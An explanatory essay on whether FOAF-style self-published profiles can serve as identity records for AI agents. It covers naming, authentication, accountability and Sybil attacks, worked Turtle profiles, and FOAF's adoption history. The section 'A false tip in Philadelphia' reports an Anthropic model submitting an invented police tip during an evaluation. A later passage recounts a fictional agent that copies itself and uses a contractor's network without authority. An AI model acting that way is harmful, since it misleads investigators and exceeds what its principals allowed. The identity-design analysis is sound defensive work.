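# FOAF-style self-published profiles as identity records for AI agents

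## What an identity record for an AI agent has to do

FOAF, short for Friend of a Friend, is a machine-readable format for describing people on the web. Since 2000, anyone with a web address has been able to publish a profile of themselves there and link it to the profiles of people they know. No central database holds these profiles, and nobody approves them. AI agents are programs built on AI models that book, buy or send messages on somebody's behalf. They now deal with strangers and need some way to identify them, which is a problem FOAF's designers would recognise.

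An identity record is anything one party can look up or receive to learn which agent it has met and who or what is responsible for that agent. The simplest kind is a self-asserted profile, such as a FOAF profile, which its subject writes and publishes without anyone else vouching for it. These profiles are attractive because they are easy to make and need no one's permission, but that is also the obvious reason to doubt them.

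Most agents still work inside one company's systems, where an administrator can find out what each of them is. This is harder in an open multi-agent system, where agents that different parties built and run can join and deal with each other without prior arrangement. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that these systems have no shared way to prove who owns an agent or who is responsible for what it does.

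### A request from an unknown buyer

Suppose a firm called Harbour Travel runs an agent that sells hotel rooms. One morning a message arrives from a purchasing agent that Harbour has never dealt with. The message gives the sender as the buying agent of a company called Northgate, and it requests a free one-week hold on forty rooms. Before granting the hold, Harbour would like answers to five questions:

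1. Which agent is this? (naming)
2. Does the sender really control that name? (authentication)
3. What can the agent do? (capability)
4. Who answers for it? (accountability)
5. Is it one of many fronts for the same party? (distinctness)

A good answer to one of these questions often doesn't answer another. ORCID, which gives researchers permanent identifying numbers, provides naming without authentication. Each number points to one researcher, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that there is no reliable way to check whether someone who presents a number is the researcher it belongs to. They raise the same problem with software requests that contain an AI system's name, since any attacker can use that name. Inside companies, even the naming is often poor. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as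 having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs send to get access to a service. When agents share a key, the request log does not show which agent made each request.

Authentication, in turn, does not show that an agent can do what its profile claims. Northgate's agent may be authentic and still fail to pay an invoice, even though its profile lists that skill. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the same AI model can give different outputs for the same input, so proving an agent's identity does not guarantee its behaviour. At best, a record can supply evidence, such as test results or past incidents.

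Accountability concerns the operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and has to answer for it. If Northgate's agent holds forty rooms and then vanishes, for example, Harbour needs to know whom to bill. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying each AI action to a human principal "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

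Distinctness is the easiest of the five to overlook. Say Harbour limits free holds to five rooms per customer. Eight agents with different names each request five rooms, and the one party behind them gets its forty rooms. This is a small Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to gain influence meant for many separate parties. Authentication doesn't prevent it, because each agent does control its own name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spoofing in which an attacker presents credentials that belong to someone else's agent from spoofing in which an attacker runs a swarm of agents whose credentials are all valid. Honest answers about accountability would expose the swarm, since all eight records would name the same operator. But a dishonest party can invent eight operators as easily as eight agents. Whether the links between profiles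 could reveal this is a question for the theory of Sybil attacks.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 shows what happens when the recipient of an agent's message can't tell who is responsible for it. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and described an invented sighting of someone near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

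Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about it until then. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

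An identity record would have helped with attribution. If the tip had included a name that led to Anthropic and a contact address, anyone who looked at it in July could have written to the company the same week. Instead, the police learned of the tip after 81 days, and only because Anthropic told them. But the record would not have prevented the model from submitting the form, because nothing in its instructions stopped it and a name on the form would not have changed them. The record also would not have made anyone check the spam folder.

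A service also has to get an agent to present its record. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a service that expects only agents can demand an ID before dealing with them, but this is harder for a service that also deals with others. A police tip line, for example, exists for members of the public, some of whom will not want to give a name. The police could instead use the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, but the paper cautions that an IP address may not reliably identify a particular agent.

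### What "an agent" can name

If the tip had included the name "Claude Haiku 4.5", the name would have led the police to the right company, because Anthropic had made the model and was also running it. But other companies build agents on Anthropic's models too. If one of those agents had sent the tip, the model's name would have led the police to Anthropic but would not have identified the operator.

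So a record has to be clear about what it is naming, and the word "agent" covers at least four things.

| Level | In the travel example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model behind Northgate's agent, which many unrelated firms may also use | Until its maker retrains or withdraws it |
| Deployed service | Northgate's purchasing agent: the model together with its instructions, tools and credentials | Until Northgate changes or retires it |
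| Running copy | One of the processes on Northgate's servers that run the purchasing agent this morning | Often minutes or hours |
| Session | The single exchange about forty rooms | Until the exchange ends |

Otsuka and colleagues find that most identity-related weaknesses arise in the deployed service. An attacker can insert text into an agent's instructions or steal its credentials without changing the underlying model. Chan and colleagues want IDs to identify individual sessions, because two sessions with the same service can behave differently if their users gave different instructions or someone hijacked one of them. They define an "instance" so narrowly that when a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer, the new answer starts a new instance with its own identity.

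Otsuka and colleagues also count an authorisation as a type of identity. A model, a service or a running copy can carry a token showing that it acts for Northgate and may spend up to a certain sum. The purchasing agent might then pass part of the job to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Each handover should narrow what the next agent may do, but no standard now in use lets Harbour verify the whole chain.

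FOAF ordinarily didn't have to handle copied or short-lived subjects. A person has one body and lives for decades, so a profile written this year will probably still describe somebody next year. Agents are easy to copy, and many of the copies are short-lived. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and the threat model in Ramil and colleagues' paper assumes that an attacker can copy models and register valid new identities at negligible cost.

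Arbel and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a fictional story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a cluster of small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. One decision traces back to an agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, but nobody claims it. The small agents no longer exist, and it is unclear how many AI actors there were. The story is less far-fetched than it sounds, since the developer of Kimi K2.5, a model already on the market, advertises that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

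They conclude that the law will need what they call thick identification in addition to thin identification. Thick identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They argue that it is needed because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and a penalty that lands on the wrong AI deters nothing. They propose a new kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate on every action it takes. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the only real question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. For a stranger deciding whether to do business, Balkin's view seems closer to right, since Harbour can bill Northgate whether one copy or a thousand took part in the booking. The case for thick identification gets stronger as operators lose track of what their agents are doing. The Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic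 took ten weeks to notice, is a mild example.

The deployed service seems the natural subject for a published profile. A session would end before anyone found its profile, and too many unrelated operators use the same model. However, a profile of Northgate's purchasing agent cannot show whether somebody has hijacked this morning's session. It also cannot reveal the kind of switch that worries Ramil and colleagues, in which an operator builds a good reputation under a valid identifier and then quietly replaces the model behind it. Chan and colleagues' design partly addresses the first problem. Their IDs can either contain information or link to it, so each message could carry a short-lived session number and a link to the longer-lived profile.

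### URIs, RDF, signatures, registries and indexes

A URI is a web-style address that names a thing. Northgate could name its purchasing agent `https://northgate.example/agents/buyer`, and software that looked up the address could get a description of the agent. Only someone who controls Northgate's website can publish at that address, but anybody can paste it into a message, so a URI by itself names the agent but doesn't authenticate the message's sender.

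RDF is a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets many of the web's standards. Every statement in RDF has three parts: a subject, a property and a value. Put informally, one statement about Northgate's agent might look like this:

```
subject:   https://northgate.example/agents/buyer
property:  operator
value:     https://northgate.example/company
```

In actual RDF the property is also a URI, so two publishers can use "operator" in the same sense without coordinating. The value can be the URI of something on another website, which links separate profiles into a network. FOAF is a vocabulary of such properties for people and other agents.

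A public-key signature lets the recipient of a message check which key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Northgate generates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key to sign the request for forty rooms, and Harbour uses the public key to check the signature. If somebody changes forty to four hundred on the way, the check fails.

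Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an ID. An attacker might alter the ID in transit, which the encryption on ordinary web connections already prevents. An attacker might forge an ID and pass it off as Northgate's, which Harbour can detect by checking for Northgate's signature, provided it has the right public key. Or an attacker might attach Northgate's genuine, signed ID to a different agent. A signature on the ID doesn't prevent this, so Harbour also needs something that ties the ID to the agent now sending the messages. Even if all three attacks are prevented, Harbour must still trust whoever wrote the ID, and a self-asserted profile is written by the party it describes. Northgate's signature under "pays within thirty days" proves that the claim came from Northgate's key, but Harbour will learn only later whether the claim is true.

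A registry is a shared list that an agent has to be on before others will recognise its name. Aircraft are registered this way, and Chan and colleagues note that a plane's tail number leads to its record of incidents and maintenance. Whoever keeps a registry can set conditions for joining, charge a fee or remove a name.

An index is a search service that copies profiles from the sites where their owners published them, much as a web search engine copies pages. There can be several indexes, and owners don't need permission from any of them to publish a profile. If one index leaves out Northgate's purchasing agent, Harbour can try another or fetch the profile directly from the URI in the message.

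## How FOAF profiles work, and one written for an AI agent

Dan Brickley and Libby Miller began FOAF in mid-2000 as part of a project called RDFWeb. They wanted software to answer questions that required data from many people's websites. In a message to the FOAF mailing list, Brickley (2009) recalled some of the original examples, such as finding recent publications by one's co-authors, or the day's web page recommendations from people who work for medical organisations. The plan was for people to publish small files about themselves and for software to combine them.

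FOAF never went through a standards body. Its founders ran it like an open-source project, with a public mailing list for proposals, and Brickley dated its last period of active development to 2004 and 2005. Brickley and Miller published the last revision, *FOAF Vocabulary Specification 0.99* (2014), in January 2014. It marked four more terms as stable and matched three FOAF classes to classes in schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines read. Dublin Core's registry entry, *FOAF Project*, now lists the project as inactive. FOAF's terms are therefore much older than today's AI agents, and nobody has been adding new ones for them.

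### From one file to many

A FOAF profile is a text file of RDF statements at a web address. The file can have any name, though `foaf.rdf` is common. The owner can add a line to the code of their homepage so that software can find the file. FOAF provides thirteen classes, which are categories of thing, and about sixty properties for writing the statements.

The broadest class for the parties in a profile is Agent, which Brickley and Miller define as "things that do stuff". Person, Organization and Group are kinds of Agent. Organization is meant for companies and societies, while a Group can be as loose as the people on a mailing list. Nothing can be both a Person and an Organization.

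Here is a short profile by an invented person, Tom Webb. He keeps it at `https://webb.example/tom.ttl`, and it also describes a woman he knows.

```
<#tom>  a foaf:Person ;
        foaf:name "Tom Webb" ;
        foaf:knows <#ana> .

<#ana>  a foaf:Person ;
        foaf:nick "ana_r" ;
        foaf:mbox <mailto:ana@northgate.example> ;
        foaf:weblog <https://ruiz.example/> ;
        rdfs:seeAlso <https://northgate.example/people/ana.ttl> .
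```

The notation is Turtle, one of several ways to write RDF. The word `a` means "is a", a semicolon introduces another statement about the same subject, and a full stop ends the description. The prefix `foaf:` marks a FOAF term. `<#ana>` is short for the file's own address with `#ana` on the end, so it is a URI that Tom made up for Ana.

`foaf:knows` links one person to another. It requires some two-way contact, but Brickley and Miller say it implies neither friendship nor endorsement. Their first design had properties called `friend` and `knowsWell`, which they removed because such terms made a vague idea look precise. People don't have to list everyone they know, so if Ana's file leaves out Tom, that isn't evidence that they have never met.

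The last line links Tom's file to Ana's, and links like this turn separate files into a network. W3C's *RDF Schema 1.1* defines `seeAlso` as pointing to something that may provide more information about the subject. A crawler, a program that fetches files and follows the links in them, can store the statements in Tom's file, follow the `seeAlso` link to Ana's file, and repeat the process from there. FOAF developers called these programs "scutters". With enough links, a scutter can collect thousands of profiles without a central directory, though it will miss any profile that no one has linked to.

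### How two descriptions become one

Suppose the crawler now fetches Ana's own file:

```
<#me>   a foaf:Person ;
        foaf:name "Ana Ruiz" ;
        foaf:mbox <mailto:ana@northgate.example> ;
        foaf:workplaceHomepage <https://northgate.example/> .
```

The crawler has descriptions of two different URIs, `tom.ttl#ana` and `ana.ttl#me`. A person can see that both describe Ana Ruiz, but software needs a rule to match them. Price, Rawles and Flach (2004) explain in *Estimating whether partial FOAF descriptions describe the same individual* that people do not have a unique URI, so FOAF tools identified them by properties such as email addresses.

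These are inverse functional properties, meaning that any one value can belong to only one thing. If P is such a property, the rule is:

> if *x* has value *v* for P, and *y* has value *v* for P, then *x* and *y* are the same thing.

`foaf:mbox`, a personal mailbox, is inverse functional. Both `tom.ttl#ana` and `ana.ttl#me` have the mailbox `ana@northgate.example`, so they are the same person, and every statement about one also holds for the other. The merged description looks like this:

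| Property | Value | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| name | Ana Ruiz | Ana |
| nick | ana_r | Tom |
| mbox | ana@northgate.example | Both |
| workplaceHomepage | northgate.example | Ana |
| weblog | ruiz.example | Tom |
| known by | Tom Webb | Tom |

Software can now find someone Tom knows who blogs and works at Northgate. It needs both files to do this, because Tom's doesn't list Ana's employer and Ana's doesn't mention Tom or the blog. FOAF developers called this operation "smushing", and Price and colleagues compare it to joining two database tables on a key field.

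Many people did not want to publish their email addresses, so FOAF has a second property, `foaf:mbox_sha1sum`. Its value is made by putting `mailto:` in front of the address and running the result through SHA-1, a function that turns any text into a 40-character string. The same address always gives the same string, so software can still merge two files that contain only the string. A spammer can't read the address off the page, although anyone who guesses it can confirm the guess. `foaf:homepage` is also inverse functional, so each homepage belongs to only one thing, though a person may have several homepages.

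Brickley and Miller define `mbox` by a mailbox's first owner, so an address that stopped working ten years ago still identifies that owner. This suits people, who change jobs and abandon accounts but want their old profiles to stay attached to them.

The rule doesn't work when two descriptions share no key, which Price and colleagues expected to happen often once programs started extracting profiles from emails and web pages. They proposed scoring how similar two descriptions are on names, phone numbers, links and other clues, then merging any pair above a threshold. For example, a mailbox beginning `simon.price` at Bristol University is a good but uncertain match for a Simon Price who works there. To get test data, they took FOAF files from the web and removed the keys, so they would know which fragments belonged together. When they wrote the paper, they had not yet used this data to learn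 the threshold or how much weight to give each clue.

A wrong key can make software merge two different people. If a married couple share an email account and both list it as their `mbox`, the software treats them as one person with two names and reports no error. Brickley and Miller's definition excludes shared mailboxes, but the people filling in profiles have to know that and comply. Software would detect the error only if the merge produced a contradiction, as when a company and one of its employees both list the `info@` address and the result is both an Organization and a Person. Wrong merges did turn up in a FOAF search engine.

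The rule also lets people add to someone's merged description without permission. Tom needed only Ana's email address to add a nickname and a blog to hers, and he could have added a false employer just as easily.

### A profile for Northgate's purchasing agent

Now suppose that Northgate publishes a FOAF profile for the purchasing agent that asked Harbour Travel for forty rooms. Northgate runs the agent but bought it from a developer, here called Quayside Software. A first attempt might look like this, with line numbers added:

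```
 1  <https://northgate.example/agents/buyer>
 2      a foaf:Agent ;
 3      foaf:name "Northgate purchasing agent" ;
 4      foaf:maker <https://quayside.example/company> ;
 5      foaf:homepage <https://northgate.example/agents/> ;
 6      foaf:mbox <mailto:buyer@northgate.example> ;
 7      foaf:interest <https://hotels.example/group-bookings> ;
 8      foaf:knows <https://harbour.example/agents/rooms> .
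```

 9  <https://harbour.example/agents/rooms>
10      rdfs:seeAlso <https://harbour.example/agents/rooms.ttl> .
```

**Lines 1 to 3** cause no trouble. The FOAF Project's *Friend of a Friend (FOAF) vocabulary*, the machine-readable version of the specification, describes an agent as a "person, group, software or physical artifact". Brickley and Miller mention that chat accounts sometimes belong to software bots, and they use Bender, the robot from *Futurama*, as an example of an agent with a gender. But FOAF has no narrower class for software, so Harbour can't tell from line 2 alone whether it is dealing with a program, a company or a person.

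**Line 4** is correct but easy to misread. `foaf:maker` links a thing to the agent that made it, which can be a company, so it is a good way to name the developer. But the developer may not be the operator. If the forty rooms go unpaid, a program that assumes the maker is responsible will bill Quayside, the developer, even if another company operates the agent.

**Line 5** could cause a false merge. It gives the page that lists all of Northgate's agents, and if the company's refunds agent gives the same page, the merge rule will treat the two as one agent. An index would then hold a single agent with two names that both buys rooms and requests refunds. Using the company's front page would be worse, since the agent would merge with Northgate itself. `foaf:logo` is also inverse functional, so a shared logo file would cause a merge too.

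Giving each service its own homepage fixes this, but it doesn't distinguish copies of the same service. Northgate may run a thousand copies of the purchasing agent, and if each one publishes a profile with the same homepage, the profiles all merge into one description. That works for readers interested in the deployed service but makes it harder to single out a faulty copy. If Northgate sets that copy's `foaf:status` to "suspended", the merged description will make the whole service look suspended.

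Merging profiles also won't catch a Sybil attack, because the rule joins only profiles that share a key, such as a homepage or mailbox, and an attacker can give each agent its own.

**Line 6** gives Harbour an email address to write to. But because FOAF ties a mailbox permanently to its first owner, any later agent that inherits `buyer@northgate.example` and lists it counts as the same agent. If Northgate replaces the purchasing agent with a different product, the new agent inherits the old one's description, good or bad. This continuity is useful when a person changes jobs, but when an operator swaps the model behind a service, it hides a change that Harbour would want to know about.

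**Line 7** is the closest FOAF comes to listing a skill. Its value is a web page, and it means that the agent is interested in the topic of that page. Brickley and Miller add that interest does not imply expertise, and that the property doesn't show whether an interest is a passing fad or a lifelong quest. Northgate's agent could therefore list an interest in group bookings even if it is bad at making them.

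**Line 8** makes the program a person. The domain of a property is the class that anything with that property belongs to, and its range is the class that its values belong to. Both the domain and the range of `foaf:knows` are Person. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, goes through these steps:

1. The purchasing agent knows Harbour's agent.
2. Anything that knows something is a Person, so the purchasing agent is a Person.
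3. Anything that something knows is a Person, so Harbour's agent is a Person.

In RDF, a property's domain lets software infer the subject's class but doesn't prevent anyone from writing the statement. W3C leaves it to applications to decide how to use the information, so a data checker might flag line 8 while a reasoner accepts it and infers the class. That inference contradicts nothing else in the profile, because every Person is an Agent and FOAF has no software class that excludes Person. An index that counts people would count two too many. A contradiction appears only if the agent also merges with Northgate, because the result is then both a Person and an Organization.

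The obvious fix is to delete line 8. Lines 9 and 10 don't depend on it, since `seeAlso` can connect any two things, and a crawler will still find Harbour's profile. The deletion loses little, because `knows` wouldn't have shown that either agent trusted the other. Northgate should also avoid using `foaf:workplaceHomepage` and `foaf:currentProject` to describe an agent's job, because they have Person as their domain as well.

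### Filling the gaps from other vocabularies

FOAF lacks several terms that Harbour needs. It has no property for the web address where another program can send the agent a request. The nearest is `foaf:jabberID`, which gives an account on the Jabber chat system. A bot may hold such an account, but the account does not specify which messages the bot will understand. FOAF also has no term for a skill, a software version, the operator's liability or a public key.

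RDF lets Northgate borrow terms from other vocabularies. In the 2005 edition of the specification, Brickley and Miller explained that no standalone format could adequately describe every side of a person, and that RDF would let different communities write their own vocabularies and mix them freely. The table shows how well this works for an agent.

| Missing item | What Northgate could borrow | What remains missing |
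|---|---|---|
| Callable address | schema.org's `EntryPoint`, with a `urlTemplate` for the address | Agreement on the messages to send there |
| Skill | schema.org's `knowsAbout`, at a stretch | A statement that the agent can do the task, and how well |
| Version | schema.org's `softwareVersion` | Any check that Northgate updates it |
| Operator | PROV-O's `actedOnBehalfOf` | Legal liability |
| Public key | The key terms used with WebID, a later system built on profiles like these | A test that the sender holds the matching private key |

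The skill row is the weakest because schema.org describes *knowsAbout* as suggesting possible expertise without implying it, and the property doesn't distinguish between levels of skill. It is also intended for people and organisations. Northgate could invent a new property for the profile, such as `northgate:canBook`, but Harbour's software would have to be able to interpret it.

The operator row is much better. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) is a W3C vocabulary for recording where data came from and who helped produce it. It includes a `SoftwareAgent` class and an `actedOnBehalfOf` property. W3C defines the delegation that this property records as giving an agent authority and responsibility for an activity, while the party it acts for "retains some responsibility for the outcome". This is close to the relationship between the purchasing agent and Northgate, but it doesn't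 specify how much responsibility Northgate retains or commit Northgate to paying for forty rooms.

People already combine the two vocabularies. SDL's *prov:Agent*, a page of documentation for a system that traces datasets back to the people, instruments and scripts behind them, pairs FOAF's name, mailbox and homepage with PROV's software class and its delegation property. Northgate's second attempt could follow the same pattern:

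```
<https://northgate.example/agents/buyer>
    a foaf:Agent , prov:SoftwareAgent ;
    foaf:name "Northgate purchasing agent" ;
    foaf:maker <https://quayside.example/company> ;
    prov:actedOnBehalfOf <https://northgate.example/company> ;
    foaf:homepage <https://northgate.example/agents/buyer.html> ;
    schema:softwareVersion "2.3" .
```

This version separates the developer from the operator, identifies the agent as software, and gives it a homepage that no other agent uses. It omits the mailbox because a successor might inherit it, so Northgate should put a contact address on the homepage.

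Because the second profile mixes vocabularies, a program that supports only FOAF can read it without error but can't interpret the operator line, which is the one Harbour most needs. Another company might express the same fact with a different property. RDF lets people publish without first agreeing on one vocabulary, but a reader still has to know the terms that a particular publisher chose.

### Leaving the judgement to the reader

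Everything in Northgate's profile could be false. In the entry for `foaf:gender`, Brickley and Miller remind readers that statements using any FOAF property will sometimes be inaccurate, misleading or outright false: "FOAF, like all open means of communication, supports lying." They ask developers to be cautious about how they present unverified information and tell users to treat it as sceptically as they would an email or a web page.

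Under FOAF's basic design, no one can reject a false file. Brickley and Miller count it as an advantage that the files merge easily even when they conflict or contain false statements, because partial descriptions from many places can then add up to something useful. They also expected crawlers with stricter security to check digital signatures, though anyone can sign a false statement as easily as a true one.

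The trade-off made sense for the uses Brickley and Miller had in mind. If a program looking for a friend's photos merges the records of two people called Ana, someone sees a stranger's photo and little harm is done. But Harbour is deciding whether to take forty rooms off the market for a week, and there may be no person checking the result. Its software would need rules that apply the scepticism Brickley and Miller ask of human readers.

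One such rule would be to record the source of every statement, as in the third column of Ana's table, and to keep it when merging statements. Harbour could then accept Northgate's word on which version of the agent it runs, while ignoring a third party's file that reuses the agent's homepage and names a different operator. Another rule would be to check whether the other party to a relationship confirms it. FOAF has a property called `made`, the reverse of `maker`, so Harbour could fetch Quayside's profile and see whether Quayside lists the purchasing agent among its products. If it doesn't, Northgate may have invented the connection, or Quayside may not have published a list. FOAF doesn't require both parties to state a relationship, so Harbour would have to decide how to treat a missing confirmation.

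## Who published FOAF profiles and who used them

In *Social networking on the semantic web*, Finin, Ding and colleagues (2005) called FOAF the most widely used subject vocabulary on the semantic web, the body of RDF data that people had put online. Their research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County had collected over 1.5 million FOAF files, nearly all from two blogging sites. Very few people had written their own.

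### The 2004 crawl

*How the Semantic Web is Being Used* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2005) describes how the group found the files in 2004. They first searched Google, Yahoo and AskJeeves for RDF files that contained FOAF terms. Google showed only the first 1,000 addresses for any query, but the searches still produced more than 10,000 files. A crawler then followed the `knows` and `seeAlso` links in these files and collected files from more than 5,400 websites.

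LiveJournal, a blogging site whose members list one another as friends, supplied 1,508,346 of the files. DeadJournal, a similar site, supplied 169,546. Ecademy, a business network, came third with 6,208.

Members of these sites filled in ordinary web forms, and the site's software turned their answers into FOAF files. When one programmer added this feature to LiveJournal, it produced more FOAF profiles than everyone else combined. The programmer recalls on a page titled *FOAF* that it put about 2.5 million more files on the web, some of them "sorely underpopulated".

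Ding and colleagues found only about 5,000 files, roughly one in 300, on sites that were not blog hosts. People had usually written these by hand. The real number was probably higher, since crawlers miss unlinked files. But even if the crawl missed nine out of ten of them, handmade files would have made up only about 3% of the total.

LiveJournal's files also linked almost only to other LiveJournal files. Paolillo and Wright, in *challenges of foaf characterization*, studied a smaller crawl from March 2004 and called the site a "black hole" for links. Only two of the about 36,000 LiveJournal files in their sample seemed to lead to FOAF files elsewhere. A large proportion of the roughly 3,000 files from other sites seemed to be photo annotations from one Melbourne man's personal website.

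To see what a network without a central host looked like, Ding and colleagues set the blog sites aside and analysed about 7,000 other files. According to the dataset's page at UMBC ebiquity, these came from 2,044 sites. In 56% of the files, the author described nobody else. The group then merged descriptions that shared a hashed email address, with at least one wrong merge along the way, and got 42,504 distinct people. A chart in the paper divides them by their `knows` links:

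| Links | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Somebody lists them, but they list nobody | 72% |
| No links in either direction | 20% |
| They list others, but nobody lists them | 5% |
| Links in both directions | 3% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 7%, but the chart's 3% is more likely correct because its four shares add up to 100%. Either way, more than nine in ten people lacked links in one direction or both. Most of them appeared only as names in someone else's file. The largest connected cluster had 24,559 people, and it was that large because a single document described more than 10,000 of them.

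`knows` links appeared in 85% of LiveJournal's files, compared with 44% of the files from non-blog sites. That isn't surprising, since LiveJournal already had a record of its users' friends and where their files were. A person writing a file by hand had to find out whether each friend had one.

### The same people on several sites

The number of profiles kept growing after the crawl. *Computing with Social Networks on the Web*, a set of slides Golbeck made some time after December 2006, puts the number at about 20 million and gives an estimate that FOAF made up around 60% of all data on the semantic web. The slides name eleven sites that generated the files automatically, including LiveJournal, DeadJournal and Ecademy. None of these sites is in Golbeck's list of the ten biggest social networks, the largest of which was MySpace, with 250 million accounts. Some 230 networks had over 675 million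 accounts in total, so about one account in thirty had a FOAF profile.

Exports from eleven sites could still have been useful if software could join them up. Golbeck and Rothstein (2008) tested this in *Linking Social Networks on the Web with FOAF* by applying the merge rule to profiles from many networks, and they report that "a significant percentage of profiles" could be merged across them. This is the best evidence that FOAF worked as its founders intended, since the sites did not have to share a database or agree on account names. However, it was researchers who combined the profiles, so the result is little evidence of whether anyone else wanted to.

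By 2011 the hosts had changed, but the pattern had changed less. Idehen (2011) quotes figures from Michael Brunnbauer for foaf-search.net, a search engine with about 3.5 million descriptions of people. The top sources were Opera's website with 247,281 documents, Ecademy with 224,875 and LiveJournal with 221,321. LiveJournal would have been far ahead if Brunnbauer had been able to index all of its more than 25 million users. He left out hi5, another large network, because its FOAF was "quite broken". A faulty export can break every member's file at once, and members who never asked for a FOAF file are unlikely to notice.

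Stuart (2012), in *FOAF Within UK Academic Web Space*, compared five semantic search engines and used the most suitable one to look for FOAF on British university sites. Most sites had none, even though the semantic web was partly an academic project and academics usually have a web page at work. The files that did exist gave little indication of who knew whom at other institutions. Brunnbauer's index did contain 176,452 documents from British academic addresses, but most came from two publication archives at the University of Southampton, so they too look like exports from a database.

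### Google reads the files, then stops

In February 2008, Google became the kind of user FOAF had been missing. Fitzpatrick (2008), in *URLs are People, Too*, announced that Google was crawling the web for public statements about who knew whom and would give the results to any developer through its Social Graph API. The crawler read FOAF and XFN, a simpler scheme in which a web page labels an ordinary link as pointing to a friend or to another page by the same person. When somebody joined a new site, the site could use the API to find the friends that person had listed elsewhere and suggest adding them.

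*Beyond Social Networking with FOAF and TopBraid* (2008) responded to the announcement by returning to a personal FOAF profile that had been "sitting neglected on the web". The post suggested that Google might later read the other vocabularies that people mixed with FOAF.

Google's first version did much less than that. On the API's mailing list, in the thread *How to be a cooperative social network?* (Newfield, 2008), Fitzpatrick described the FOAF support as "currently very weak". He had looked at the few largest sites that published FOAF and written "a quick & dirty parser" for what he found there. It ignored, among other things, the property for a person's name on AOL's chat service. He intended to improve it within days, but at launch Google would skip any part of an individual's valid profile that those large sites didn't use. Fitzpatrick also told site owners that the easiest and probably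 most important first step was to add XFN's "me" links, which did not require FOAF.

The service lasted four years. On 20 January 2012, Google's *Renewing old resolutions for the new year* announced that the API "isn't experiencing the kind of adoption we'd like" and would close on 20 April. Some developers did depend on it. One of them, in *Google are about to murder a good friend of mine*, describes giving the API the address of a Twitter profile and getting back a list of the same person's profiles on other sites. The closure didn't remove any of the independently published FOAF files from the web, but anyone who had relied on Google for such lists now had to find another index or crawl the web themselves.

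### What is still in use

Nobody seems to have published a broad count of personal FOAF files since then. More recent figures concern FOAF's terms, which outlived the profiles because people found them useful for describing other things. Linked Open Vocabularies, a catalogue of RDF terms, gives an undated count of 6,852,815 uses of `foaf:primaryTopic`, which links a document to its subject, such as a protein or a town, in 102 datasets. Semantic Farm, another catalogue, includes FOAF in collections for German research data on culture, earth science and agriculture. A library can use `foaf:name` for writers who never published a FOAF profile, including those who died centuries ago.

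Linked data has remained a specialist practice with patchy upkeep. *Eat your own KR* (2025) reports on an index of 870 SPARQL endpoints, which are public services that answer queries about RDF data. On average, only about 300 responded at any one time. The researchers checked 339 endpoints for information about where the data came from, and only 25 had datasets with enough of it to compare two quality measures. Most of these publishers hadn't provided the details a stranger would need to hold someone accountable, even though they had technical staff and a professional interest in good descriptions.

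Other kinds of machine-readable descriptions have become common. Brinkmann (2025) reports that 51.25% of the pages in an October 2024 crawl contained structured data, up from 5.7% in 2010. The most popular vocabulary was schema.org. Between 2017 and 2024, the number of websites that described products this way grew from 581,000 to 3.3 million, and the number that described local businesses grew from 231,000 to 1.5 million. So website owners will publish machine-readable descriptions of themselves and their goods, but they don't use FOAF to do it, and the descriptions mostly aren't about people's friends.

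### Why so few people wrote their own

People have offered four main explanations for FOAF's weak uptake, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A person who wrote a FOAF profile in 2004 got little in return, because few programs did anything with it. When Google launched its API, Fitzpatrick said that the information was already out there but no applications were really consuming it, according to eWeek's *Google Delivers Social Graph API*. Newfield, who ran a social site, complained that the site would get no benefit from taking part until its users added links in both directions between their profiles there and their profiles on other sites. The neglected profile whose owner returned to it after Google's announcement also fits this explanation, though that is only one person.

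FOAF didn't become widely used even after Google began reading profiles and offering the data through its API. Google only passed the data on, so someone who published a profile would notice a benefit only if another site used the API to find their friends, and few sites did. Search engines, by contrast, read Schema.org markup directly, and shops care how they appear in search results. That probably explains much of Schema.org's growth, although website-building software that adds the markup automatically must have helped too.

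**Files took effort to write and host.** The gap between 5,000 handmade files and 1.5 million exported ones suggests that effort mattered a great deal, but effort doesn't fully explain why FOAF was missing from most British university sites, where hosting a small text file would have been easy. Some site owners also worried that exporting would strain their systems. Newfield thought that complete files for every user "could be huge, and potentially slow to generate". Julian Bond, Ecademy's webmaster, replied that a site could make one small file per person from the same database queries that already produced the profile page, and keep copies to reduce the load. Ecademy had been doing this for years, so exporting can't have been prohibitively difficult for sites.

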